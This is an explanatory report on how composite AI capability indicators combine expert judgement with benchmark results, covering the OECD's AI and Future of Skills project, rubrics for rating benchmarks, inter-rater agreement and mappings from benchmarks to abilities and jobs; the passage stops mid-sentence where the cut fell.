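# Combining expert judgement and benchmark results in composite AI capability indicators

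## What is a composite AI capability indicator, and why use both experts and tests?

A composite AI capability indicator is a number or level that summarises how well AI systems perform in a broad area, such as understanding language. It combines several pieces of evidence under a stated rule. Some of the evidence comes from testing AI systems, and some comes from experts, who pick the tests, interpret the scores and estimate performance where nobody has run a test. International organisations and research groups build these indicators mainly for readers who need to know what AI can do but cannot follow the technical results.

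A labour ministry might want to know how good AI is at using language, dealing with people and handling objects. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation best known for its economic and education statistics, looked for evidence on all three for a June 2025 report. It found thousands of language tests. It found few tests that address the full complexity of social interaction, so its experts worked largely from examples of particular systems, including a chatbot and a robot dog. For handling objects, which roboticists call manipulation, it found 11 benchmark tasks, but nothing that comprehensively covered harder work such as unloading a dishwasher or helping someone get dressed.

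So the ministry has too many numbers for language and too few for the rest. Even the language numbers are of limited help. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a short article accompanying the report, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. An official who reads that figure learns almost nothing about whether the model could negotiate a contract or manage a class of rowdy children.

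### The basic terms

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. The task is to answer the problems, the metric counts answers that match the correct one exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the problems and the scoring, but the claim that they measure mathematical reasoning needs justification.

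A direct measure is a result from running an AI system on a test, benchmark or competition, such as a GSM8K score or a result at RoboCup, where robots play football. Expert judgement is a rating or estimate from a knowledgeable person who does not run the test. For instance, a computer scientist might read a question from an adult numeracy test and rate how likely it is that current AI could answer it.

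A capability is an underlying ability that shows itself across many tasks. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that policymakers care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about any particular mathematics benchmark, because mathematical ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. Inferring a general ability from one task is often safe enough with people, but much less so with machines. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s, then needed another 20 years to reach human level at Go, which looks to a person like the same sort of game (José Hernández-Orallo, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*).

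The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, part of the 2025 report, gives two reasons for measuring capabilities rather than listing the tasks AI can do. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of work tasks, far too many for a readable summary, and most of them draw on several abilities that AI may affect differently.

A composite indicator combines several separate measures into one number or level by a stated rule. The idea is much older than its use in AI. The standard guide, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), uses as a worked example the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations built to compare countries. That index combines eight figures, including patents per head, exports of medium- and high-technology products and average years of schooling. For AI, the equivalent might be an average over ten language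 benchmarks, or a level from 1 to 5 that a panel assigns after studying the scores.

Validity is how far a measure reflects what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics examination that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a system can solve problems with large, awkward numbers. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. Reliability is low if a benchmark score changes a lot when researchers change the names of people in the word problems, or if two experts rate the same question differently. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a system that has memorised the answers to a test will score high every time, but its score is useless as evidence of reasoning.

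Kearns gives a statistical reason for combining measures. If many benchmarks each measure mathematical reasoning with some error, the errors should partly cancel when the scores are averaged, by the law of large numbers. This holds when the errors are independent. If systems have seen the answers to most of the benchmarks in training, those scores will all be too high, and averaging will not remove the shared error.

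### Direct and indirect measures

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from the OECD's project on AI and the Future of Skills. Staneva's *Overview*, in the project's 2023 volume, divides measures of AI into direct and indirect ones. Direct measures are quantitative results from standardised tests of AI systems. They include benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, as well as test datasets and competitions. Indirect measures come from experts' second-hand evaluation of such results. They include expert surveys, literature reviews, and validations such as the US Food and Drug Administration's assessment of medical AI. Staneva adds that all of these ultimately rest on direct measures.

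The distinction between direct measures, such as tests, and indirect ones, such as expert judgement, is not always clear. Staneva classifies Stanford University's annual AI Index report under expert surveys, while the OECD in 2025 described it as discussing capabilities purely in terms of benchmark performance. Both descriptions are partly right, since people compile the report and much of what they compile is test scores. Indirect measures also can't rest on direct ones where no test exists. An expert estimating whether a robot could dress a frail patient, for example, has no score to evaluate and can only draw on knowledge of related work.

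### The four jobs of experts

When building an indicator, experts choose the tests, say which capability each test measures, combine the results, and estimate performance where tests are missing.

The first step in building a composite indicator is choosing which data to include. The OECD's 2008 handbook acknowledges that this choice "can be quite subjective", because there may be no single definitive set. It advises builders to start from what they want to measure, not from what data are available. This is hard to do in AI, where there are thousands of language tests but very few tests of social skill. Even for language, builders have to choose among the tests. The OECD's reviewers sampled half of the roughly 40 kinds of language task that researchers usually distinguish, then looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. Another team might reasonably have chosen different tasks.

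Next, someone must decide which abilities each test measures. GSM8K is nominally a mathematics test, but a system that misreads the English will also fail it. Hernández-Orallo considers it impractical to look for tests that isolate a single ability in every kind of subject, human or machine. It is more practical to accept a many-to-many relation between tests and abilities, and to have experts decide which abilities each test draws on. Their decision on whether GSM8K counts towards language as well as reasoning affects both indicators.

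Combining results is difficult partly because they come in different units. Hernández-Orallo notes that a 90% success rate on ImageNet cannot be averaged with 72% on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, or with 570 points in the video game Pacman. The scores also often come from different systems, so their average would not describe any real system. Even when the scores are on a common scale, someone has to set the weights, meaning how much each component counts. Suppose system A scores 90 on reading and 50 on dialogue, while system B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B is ahead, 72.5 to 70. If reading counts double, A is ahead by about 77 to 72. The right weighting depends on what the indicator is for, so it cannot be determined from the scores alone.

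The experts' remaining job is to estimate performance where there are no tests. Elliott's argument in *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, the closing chapter of the 2023 volume, implies that this need is permanent. While a task is far beyond every existing system, nobody publishes results on it, and judgement is the only source of information. When researchers begin to make progress, benchmarks appear and become the main source, although experts still have to select and interpret them. After systems have mastered the task, researchers lose interest and stop reporting results, so judgement is again the only source. Test results are therefore concentrated on the tasks researchers are currently working on, which change over time, and are missing for many easier and harder tasks.

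Elliott expects experts to do well in those gaps. They should easily agree about tasks that are clearly too easy or too hard for current systems, but disagree in active research areas, where only some of them know the latest results. This seems right for the easy tasks but less certain for the hard ones, because experts can agree and still be wrong. In a fast-moving field, they can agree that a task is out of reach not long before a system does it.

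### Indices that look automatic

For some indices, a program collects published scores and computes the result without an expert panel. These indices don't need expert estimates, but they still depend on human judgement, because people chose which benchmarks to include, what the total is meant to measure, and which formula to use. Even a plain average involves a choice of weights, since it counts every benchmark equally.

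More elaborate methods derive the weights from statistical patterns in the scores. Kearns calls such statistical models "opinionated versions of dimensionality reduction", meaning that they compress many scores into a few numbers and that their assumptions affect the results. The methods don't identify what those numbers measure, so someone has to decide whether they represent reasoning ability or, as Kearns suspects of some published examples, little more than the size of the AI model.

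According to the OECD's handbook on composite indicators, building one in any field depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on universally accepted scientific rules. The handbook contrasts newer composites with gross domestic product, which combines very different goods and services but weights them by their relative prices, a method backed by some 50 years of theory. AI capabilities such as language comprehension and dexterity have no relative prices to use as weights.

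For this reason some statisticians would rather publish only a set of separate indicators. Their opponents reply that a single figure can capture something real and that it gets policymakers' attention, which a table of forty figures will not. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute, but it lists the danger that a composite can lead to bad policy if it ignores aspects of performance that are hard to measure. This bears directly on the ministry's problem, because an index of AI built only from available benchmarks would mostly cover language and images, and would leave out much of what nurses, plumbers and teachers do. To include that work, its makers would have to use expert estimates, at least for now.

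### What a useful indicator has to do

Staneva compares the OECD project's intended measures to economic growth, inflation and the unemployment rate, which help non-specialists understand a complicated situation and decide whether to act. The AI measures should be valid, reliable and fair, where fair means that they treat different AI systems equally. Beyond these general qualities, the project adopted four criteria.

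An indicator should be understandable, which in practice meant five to ten measures, each with a few levels and a description in words of what AI can do at each level. It should also cover every key aspect of AI that matters for its large-scale effects. Staneva sees no conflict between these demands, because each headline measure will consist of many components that interested users can examine separately. That is fair, but most policymakers will read only the headline measures, so what they learn depends heavily on how well the experts have combined the components.

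A composite indicator should be repeatable, so that successive rounds show change. This requires standardised instruments and an institution that keeps collecting the experts' input. By 2025 the OECD had replaced "repeatable" in its list with "responsive", meaning that the indicator should be updated systematically to track AI's progress. Keeping up is difficult. The OECD finalised its first ratings in November 2024 and published them in June 2025, but they did not cover newer "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. It planned an update for early 2026.

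Finally, an indicator should be policy relevant. For the OECD, this means it must compare AI with human abilities, so that readers can see where AI might replace people and where it might support them. Elliott reports that most benchmarks offer no human comparison, and that those that do often rely on small samples of people or on specialists.

### How the OECD came to combine the two

The OECD at first planned to base the project on expert judgement alone. In a 2016 pilot study, it took questions from its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and asked experts whether AI could answer them. This approach was attractive because large numbers of adults had already taken the test, so AI could be compared with people immediately. Elliott recounts that the original proposal for the full project kept this approach. The team assumed that experts would have benchmark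 results in mind when rating AI, but it did not intend to use the results themselves.

In 2019 and 2020 the project reviewed ways of classifying and testing skills, drawing on fields such as child development and animal cognition. The AI experts it consulted repeatedly objected that human tests measure differences that matter between people, which are not necessarily the differences that matter between machines. A person who does well on one reading test very probably has a general ability that will carry over to the next, but Staneva reports the experts' concern that an AI system's high performance on one task does not presuppose any such ability. When asked what AI could do, the experts also tended to talk about benchmarks.

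The project therefore took several approaches at once during 2021 and 2022. It ran further rounds of expert ratings, some on school and adult tests and others on practical tasks from occupational examinations, such as a nurse moving a paralysed patient. It also commissioned specialists to work out how to select good direct measures, sort them by capability and merge them into a few figures comparable with human skills. The project had turned to tests partly because of the difficulties with expert judgement, but it still needed experts to choose, interpret and combine the tests.

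Elliott concluded in 2023 that expert judgements and direct measures are both necessary and "cannot be entirely separated". The new plan was to describe each capability as a series of levels, with example tasks for each level. Small teams of specialists would link existing benchmarks to the levels they covered, other specialists would review their work, and expert judgement would fill in the levels that no benchmark covered. The OECD released the result, nine scales of five levels each, in beta form on 3 June 2025. The OECD (2026) has since compared the AI ratings on these scales with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI may affect over the next five to ten years.

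## How do experts decide which benchmarks are good enough to use?

Experts usually decide by rating each benchmark against a checklist. They agree well on things they can look up, such as whether the scoring is automated. They agree much less on whether the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to, which is what the makers of a capability index most need to know.

When the OECD project turned to direct measures, it found no established method for judging them that worked across all of AI, so Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, two of the project's specialists, wrote their own. They took its structure from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, an American guide to testing people.

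### The 18 facets

Their rubric has 18 facets, each a multiple-choice question about a benchmark, competition or dataset (which they call an "evaluation instrument"). The validity facets cover what the instrument measures, the consistency facets cover how it measures it, and the fairness facets cover whether it treats all AI systems equally. The grouping is loose in places. For example, the fairness facets include ambition, which is about whether the designers had short-term or long-term goals.

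The last column of the table gives the number of instruments on which the raters did not all choose the same value. These counts come from the first stage of a trial that *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) reported for 23 instruments.

| Group | Facet | Values the rater chooses from | Disagreements (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Capability | task performance; capability | 14 |
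| Validity | Coverage | biased; representative | 10 |
| Validity | Specificity | specific; contaminated by other skills | 11 |
| Validity | Purpose | research; conformity with a standard; other | 1 |
| Validity | Realism | toy; game; realistic; real life | 5 |
| Validity | Reference | absolute score; score relative to, say, people | 5 |
| Consistency | Reliability | reliable; not reliable; unclear | 7 |
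| Consistency | Variation | fixed items; altered items; generated items | 8 |
| Consistency | Adjustability | unstructured; analysable by features such as difficulty; adaptive | 12 |
| Consistency | Judgeability | manual scoring; automated; mixed | 1 |
| Consistency | Containedness | isolated from outside influences; partly; not | 1 |
| Consistency | Reproducibility | not reproducible; partly random; exact | 8 |
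| Fairness | Partiality | partial; impartial | 7 |
| Fairness | Ambition | short term; long term | 12 |
| Fairness | Antecedents | created for AI; adapted from human tests | 4 |
| Fairness | Autonomy | autonomous system; coupled with, say, people; component | 3 |
| Fairness | Objectivity | loose; customised to each participant; independent specification | 1 |
| Fairness | Progression | one moment; development over time | 1 |

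Some facets have a preferred value. A more reliable instrument is better, for example, if all else is equal. Other facets, such as how narrow the tested task is, only describe the instrument. Testing a narrow task like protein folding is fine, but Cohn and Hernández-Orallo point out that nobody can infer a wider capability from the result alone.

### Applying the facets to GSM8K

Capability, Coverage, Specificity, Reliability, Variation and Partiality matter most for an index. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, closely enough in 2025 to show how a rater might proceed, though GSM8K was not in the trial.

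The rater first has to decide whether GSM8K tests a task or a capability. The paper that introduced it describes it as a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests a task, but also as useful for probing the informal reasoning of language models, which suggests a capability.

A benchmark has good coverage if its items fairly represent what it is meant to measure. GSM8K covers school word problems quite well because its problem writers worked from a diverse set of starting prompts. However, it looks biased as a test of mathematical reasoning in general, since the problems need only basic arithmetic.

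An instrument is specific if its results reflect only the intended skill. Otherwise the rater marks it as contaminated, which here means that other skills affect the score, not that test questions have leaked into training data. The GSM8K paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require calculation. All of these skills are part of the task if the target is solving word problems, but reading and calculation contaminate the score if the target is reasoning.

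The next two facets are easier to judge. GSM8K is probably reliable, because it has many problems and its creators reported standard deviations over several runs. Its items are fixed, so every system gets the same wording. Bean and colleagues would add reworded versions, since language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. The rubric favours items that a program generates afresh, although Cohn and Hernández-Orallo warn that a learning system might learn how the generator works.

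Partiality concerns advantages that should not influence the result. The GSM8K paper gave its own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so teams that supply one may score higher than teams that don't. Raters might disagree about whether this makes the benchmark partial or is the teams' fault.

So the ratings for Coverage and Specificity depend on the rating for Capability, and two careful raters who agree on every fact about GSM8K could still differ on all three. Cohn and colleagues saw the same dependence in their data. Raters judged every instrument they classed as testing task performance to be specific, as the rubric's instructions suggest they should. They judged most of those they classed as testing a capability to be contaminated. This is a problem for anyone building a capability index, because most of the benchmarks that test a capability have scores that also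 reflect other skills.

### The trial on 36 instruments

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo applied the facets to 36 instruments. They wanted ones that were popular, in current use and varied in subject, and on which progress would require real advances in AI, not just tricks specific to the test. They found most of them in online repositories, surveys, the American and French national measurement institutes, and competitions at AI conferences. Twelve tested reasoning and 11 tested language, but only one tested social and emotional skills. Because they chose the instruments deliberately, not at random, the percentages may not hold for the thousands of others.

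The raters were four undergraduate and graduate students in AI-related subjects, whom the two researchers chose by interview. All four rated the first batch of two instruments, which the researchers had already rated themselves, and then a second batch of 11. The researchers judged the ratings consistent enough to assign only two students to each of the ten instruments in the third batch and the 13 in the fourth. Nearly two-thirds of the instruments were therefore rated by only two students each. The students rated independently, then compared notes and changed some ratings as a result, but they did not have to reach a consensus.

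About 27% of the 36 instruments were rated as biased in coverage, and about a third as also measuring skills they weren't meant to test. Nearly all used fixed datasets, and most were reliable. Around 80% were realistic, though few took place in real life. Some 90% seemed impartial, but Cohn and Hernández-Orallo think the true figure may be lower, because partiality is hard to detect from a benchmark's documentation. Only one instrument tested AI systems working with people, which is a serious gap for an index meant to inform labour policy.

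These shares are not very stable. After the first 23 instruments, about half had been rated contaminated, rather than a third. The 27% rated biased does not correspond to a definite set of instruments, because the 2022 analysis counted each rater's vote as a quarter or a half of an instrument, so scattered votes could add up. The raters consistently called only two instruments biased: ImageNet, the picture-recognition test, and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. An index builder who wanted to drop the biased benchmarks would know roughly how many there were but have no agreed list.

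ImageNet was also the only instrument that more than half the raters found partial, despite being one of the most popular in the history of AI. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo suggest that some kinds of partiality become apparent only after years of use. If so, raters will tend to overestimate the fairness of new benchmarks.

### Where the raters disagreed

Across the 36 instruments, the students agreed consistently on Purpose, Judgeability, Containedness, Objectivity, Autonomy and Progression. They agreed moderately on Reference, Realism, Reproducibility, Variation and Partiality. They agreed least on Capability, Coverage, Specificity, Adjustability and Ambition, differing on a third to a half of the instruments.

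Some of the good agreement arose because there was little to disagree about. Under Purpose, for example, nearly every instrument exists to promote research. The poor agreement on Capability, Coverage and Specificity is more worrying than it looks, because each offers only two options, so raters will often agree by chance. In the third batch, with two raters per instrument, the students agreed on Capability for four instruments out of ten, on Specificity for five and on Coverage for six. Chance alone would produce about five. Agreement was better in the earlier batches, where all four students agreed on Capability for five of the 13 instruments and on each of the other two facets for seven, when chance alone would produce one or two. These are small numbers, but they don't support relying on two raters for these facets.

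Cohn and colleagues give several reasons for the disagreement. Some instruments have too little documentation to show what they measure, and others have too much, with one paper discussing task performance and another a capability. Some questions are also open to interpretation. For example, object recognition could be a visual capability or a specific task.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that raters can apply the facets "relatively reliably". That seems right for the facets that describe how a test runs, but not for the three that determine whether a benchmark belongs in a capability index. For example, before the builders of a language index add SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test in the trial, they need to know whether it measures comprehension or only the task of finding answers in a passage, whether its questions represent reading in general, and how far other skills affect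 the score. Everyone agrees that a computer can mark the test, but that doesn't help much with these questions. SQuAD 2.0 was also among eight language instruments with particularly many "contaminated" votes, perhaps because almost any use of language draws on other knowledge and skills.

### Later audits with expert raters

It would be easy to blame the students' inexperience, but later audits used more experienced people and ran into much the same difficulty.

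For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria for designing, implementing, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. They scored 24 benchmarks at 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and regarded 10 as reasonably good. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on a score, so the final scores don't show any initial disagreement. MMLU, the older test on which MMLU-Pro builds, came last with an average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of hard science questions, got 11.0. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and for 14 the developers had neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported any statistical uncertainty.

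These are useful things to know about a benchmark, and many of the faults would be easy to fix. But Reuel and colleagues left out criteria that outsiders would find difficult to assess. These include validity (called construct validity when the target is an abstract ability), which only specialists in each field could judge, so a benchmark could do well on their checklist and still test the wrong thing. They also gave all criteria equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a definition of the tested ability.

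Bean and colleagues studied construct validity directly and on a much larger scale. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with a language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers, matched to papers by field, accepted 445 and answered a long list of questions about each.

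Almost every paper had a weakness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format rather than the skill. Such interference from the format is contamination as defined in the rubric. The review's recommendations include measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon" and choosing a representative sample of tasks, which are equivalent to Specificity and Coverage, respectively.

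One reviewer coded each paper, and a second independently coded a random 46 of them as a check. The reviewers agreed 68.1% of the time on average. Bean and colleagues also report an average kappa of 0.524, which they call moderate. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Their version is (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*), where *k* is the number of possible answers to a question and *P* is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree.

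Agreement varied widely around this average. Reviewers agreed about 95% of the time on whether the benchmark was publicly available, but only 38% on how its creators had sampled the tasks and 32% on how closely the tasks resembled real use. They agreed only 54% of the time (a kappa of 0.07) even on whether a paper defined what it was measuring, so the review's finding that 78.2% of papers do is less reliable than its precision suggests. Reviewers did agree 95% of the time on one judgement, whether the task could plausibly measure its target at all, but this is a minimal requirement.

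### Audits from 2026

Even the benchmarks used to test the newest models often lack an explicit statement of what ability they measure. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine coding benchmarks from the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the leading models of October 2026. The researchers dropped one from this part of the analysis because its introductory blog post gave too little information. Only two of the other eight had an explicit statement of the ability measured. For the remaining six, one of the researchers inferred it from the tasks. One person's reading is weak evidence for such a label, as Berndt and colleagues partly concede when they say that an inferred label does not show what a benchmark's creators intended. Seven of the eight benchmarks reported the share of tasks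 passed, which may be good evidence that a system can write working code, but much weaker evidence that it can work out requirements, design a system or review someone else's changes.

The main weakness of safety benchmarks is coverage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only 34% specified which risks they covered. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195, of which 165 were in English only. Whether this makes them partial depends on what they claim to measure, but it suggests that the students' 90% figure for impartiality was too high, at least if it includes safety tests.

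More precise questions improve agreement. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two independent codings of 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions matched in 92% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. The coders used a fixed rubric and a three-point scale, and they recorded only which properties each benchmark scores. That is much easier to determine from the documentation than whether a benchmark represents a broad ability. The same approach could help with an index if its builders first define each ability, such as language comprehension, and then have raters check benchmarks for each of its components. The builders would still have to defend their definitions, but it would be easier to see where people disagreed.

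Raters find it harder to agree even on individual test questions when the target is vague. In *BenchBrowser* (2026), ten people judged whether questions from existing benchmarks were relevant to a short description of a use case. Their agreement was low for several sets of questions. When the description was of an abstract ability, they sometimes rejected questions that fitted the original designer's intention because they had understood the description differently.

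Experts also need clear definitions when they use a language model to assess benchmarks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) used one to label papers on benchmarks for AI agents, and checked its labels on 54 papers, each also labelled by two experts. The model generally matched the experts well, but it tended to find that papers met the criteria more often than the experts did. The researchers needed three rounds to refine their definitions before the final run.

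### Checking the raters against the scores

Researchers can also test experts' labels against data. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, AI models should rank in a similar order on both, and in a less similar order on a benchmark that measures something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight with unusable results, and compared the rankings.

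One of their clearest cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. An expert who read the items with bias in mind could easily miss that they may also test reasoning.

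A shared benchmark format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. An index that includes five reasoning tests in the same format may therefore measure the format as well as reasoning.

This method can't replace the raters, since people still have to label the benchmarks before anyone can test the labels. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which makes strong models do well on almost everything. That may partly explain why rankings on reasoning benchmarks were often as similar to rankings on knowledge benchmarks as to one another, which is their most troublesome result for a capability index. Experts may have good reasons for treating reasoning and knowledge as separate capabilities, but they can't assume that existing benchmarks measure them separately.

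## How are benchmarks matched to the capabilities they test?

Capability indicators are named after abilities, such as language or reasoning, but benchmarks are usually named after tasks, such as question answering, so someone has to decide which abilities each benchmark tests. One benchmark often draws on several. HEART-MET, a French-led competition for assistive robots, includes a task where robots answer a person's spoken questions. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro give its success rate as 50% to 80%. The robots first turn the speech into text and then look for an answer, so the score doesn't show how many failures come from mishearing and how many from misunderstanding. An index builder could count the score towards hearing, language or both.

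Experts have matched benchmarks to capabilities in two ways. Some assign whole benchmarks to abilities, which is quick but leaves a lot to their discretion. Others rate what each question demands, which gives a much finer match but was too laborious for large collections until language models could do the rating.

### Sorting the French and US evaluation campaigns

The OECD commissioned two mappings of whole benchmarks for its 2023 volume. In one, Messina and colleagues sorted the evaluation campaigns of two national measurement institutes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the French Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE). An evaluation campaign is an organised test of AI systems or robots on a common task, sometimes repeated over many years.

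The evaluation campaigns were divided into language processing, computer vision and robotics, and then into sub-fields by the type of input a system receives and what it does with that input. Each sub-field was split into high-level and low-level tasks. A high-level task is something people commonly do that takes some intelligence, such as translating a news article. A low-level task is a step towards a high-level one, such as identifying who is speaking in a recording. The classification also included whether one trained model or a chain of modules did the whole task, because a chain can perform no better than its weakest module.

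The resulting tables list tasks with their typical success rates. These rates were above 99% for face recognition but below 15% for searching television footage and other videos for a specific person, object or place. Robots working without human help had estimated success rates of at most 20% on a NIST board of pegs, gears and nuts, and at most 10% on boards with belts or loose cables.

The exercise was perhaps most useful for the gaps it found. There were no benchmarks for how effectively people and robots work together, and automated reasoning was at such an early stage that Messina and colleagues could find no shared test of it. They also list agriculture, finance, health care, science and transport as lacking official benchmarks, although agriculture is an odd entry because LNE ran two of the farm-robot contests in their own tables. They could easily match some human abilities in O*NET,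 the US database of occupations, to AI tasks, but could not match inductive reasoning to any specific task.

These gaps are systematic because companies usually pay for an evaluation only once a technology has reached some maturity and has commercial potential. Many of the tasks AI is worst at are therefore never tested, so an average over the tested tasks would tend to overstate AI's capabilities.

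Messina and colleagues acknowledge that there is no set method for assessing how difficult a task is. The difficulty column in their tables mostly gives success rates, but these come from evaluation campaigns dating from the late 1990s to the early 2020s and depend heavily on the scoring method. Machine translation, for example, scored about 35% on an automatic measure that accepted only one correct translation, and over 70% when people judged the results. For many tasks, the human level is 100% by definition because people wrote the reference answers and removed the doubtful cases, so the comparison is with an ideal person, which is of limited use to a labour ministry.

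The categories are also closer to engineering specialities than to abilities. For example, answering written and spoken questions are in different sub-fields, although anyone building an indicator of comprehension would want to group them.

### Matching language tasks to human competence

For the other OECD mapping, Graham, a specialist in language processing, listed 33 research areas and described the human skill that corresponds to each. Areas that correspond to reading or listening count as language understanding, and those that also involve writing or speaking count as language generation. Graham then estimated the minimum competence a person would need for most of these tasks, from below average to specialist.

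Graham reviewed the main benchmarks in 12 areas and placed the best systems of mid-2022 in each area on a five-step scale: early-stage research, mid-level, advanced, human parity and super-human. The F-scores in the table combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of all the right answers that it finds.

| Research area | Human competence needed | Placement of best systems | Main evidence |
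|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | Specialist | Super-human | Scale of search is beyond any person |
| Machine translation | Specialist | Human parity | Equal to human translators in blind tests of news translation |
| Question answering | Average to high | Human parity | Excellent results on SQuAD and similar tests |
| Speech recognition | Below average | Human parity | Researchers already discussing parity |
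| Working out what "it" refers to | Average to high | Advanced | F-score of about 81% |
| Text classification | Average to high | Advanced | Accuracy of 75% to 90% |
| Parsing sentence structure | Specialist | Advanced | About 97% in English, 93% in Chinese |
| Essay scoring | Specialist | Advanced | About 80% weighted kappa |
| Authorship verification | Specialist | Advanced | F-score of about 95%, on fan fiction only |
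| Parsing meaning | Specialist | Mid-level | High accuracy, mostly in English |
| Task-oriented dialogue | Specialist | Mid-level | F-score of about 71%, against 75% for people |
| Open-ended dialogue | Below average | Mid-level | About 52 out of 100 from human judges |

Graham gives reasons for every placement but calls the result "a rough guide", and another expert could defend different choices in several cases. Researchers had tested both kinds of parsing mainly on English, but Graham kept only the parsing of meaning at mid-level for that reason. Task-oriented dialogue systems scored within four points of people but stayed at mid-level because the test data resembled the training data. Authorship verification reached the advanced level even though its only test was on fan fiction and the scoring favoured systems that declined to decide hard cases.

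Graham made similar decisions in the column on human competence. Almost anyone can tell who gave the letter to whom in "Mary gave John the letter", but the systems have to mark up the sentence in a formal notation, which only a trained linguist can do. Graham rated the skill of using the notation and classed the task as specialist. For speech recognition, Graham rated only the understanding of speech, which takes little competence, although the systems have to produce a written transcript.

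Where the goal is to label data as a person would, Graham used only the lowest three steps of the scale, because the human labels define the correct answer. Essay scoring therefore can't reach human parity on this scale, however well systems perform.

Graham revisited the placements in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and left both kinds of dialogue at mid-level, partly because the new systems still had clear weaknesses and partly because nobody had independently tested them on the relevant benchmarks. This caution was consistent with the method, but as a result the map barely reflected what Graham called a breakthrough. Graham also did not combine the 12 placements into one level for language, and described the work as a first step towards an index.

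### From benchmarks to abilities to jobs

In an earlier project, *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) used cognitive abilities to connect benchmarks with work, so they could study which occupations AI research might affect. They linked 59 generic work tasks, taken from worker surveys and an occupational database, to 14 abilities, and linked those abilities to 328 benchmarks, rather than matching benchmarks to tasks directly.

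The 14 abilities come from a list that Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold compiled by merging categories from human psychology, research on animal minds, and AI. They include visual processing, navigation, planning, communication, and metacognition (judging one's own abilities and chances of success). Their main rule was to list two abilities separately if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

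Annotators used a rubric for each ability to decide whether a task or benchmark needed it. Suppose they decide that answering a benchmark's questions about photographs and checking a warehouse delivery against an order both need visual processing and language comprehension. The benchmark is then connected to warehouse work, even though it wasn't designed to test it.

For the framework, Tolan and colleagues measured research intensity, meaning how much work researchers were doing on each benchmark. They did not use benchmark scores, which can't simply be averaged across benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo describes a closely related mapping that counted the papers or media articles mentioning a benchmark. He warns that such figures measure the intensity of research on an ability, not how strong AI is at it. Elliott argues that researchers lose interest in tasks that AI has mastered. If so, the figures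 could mislead readers about AI's strength, because a mastered ability might show as little research activity as one that nobody had attempted.

The yes-or-no annotation is also coarse. A multiplication table and a mathematics olympiad problem both need quantitative reasoning, so this rubric can't distinguish them.

### Rating every question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) turns the yes-or-no rubric into a set of scales and applies them to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo is the senior author, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026.

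The method has 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand that a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, metacognition, and mind modelling, which means working out what others believe and want. Five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge:

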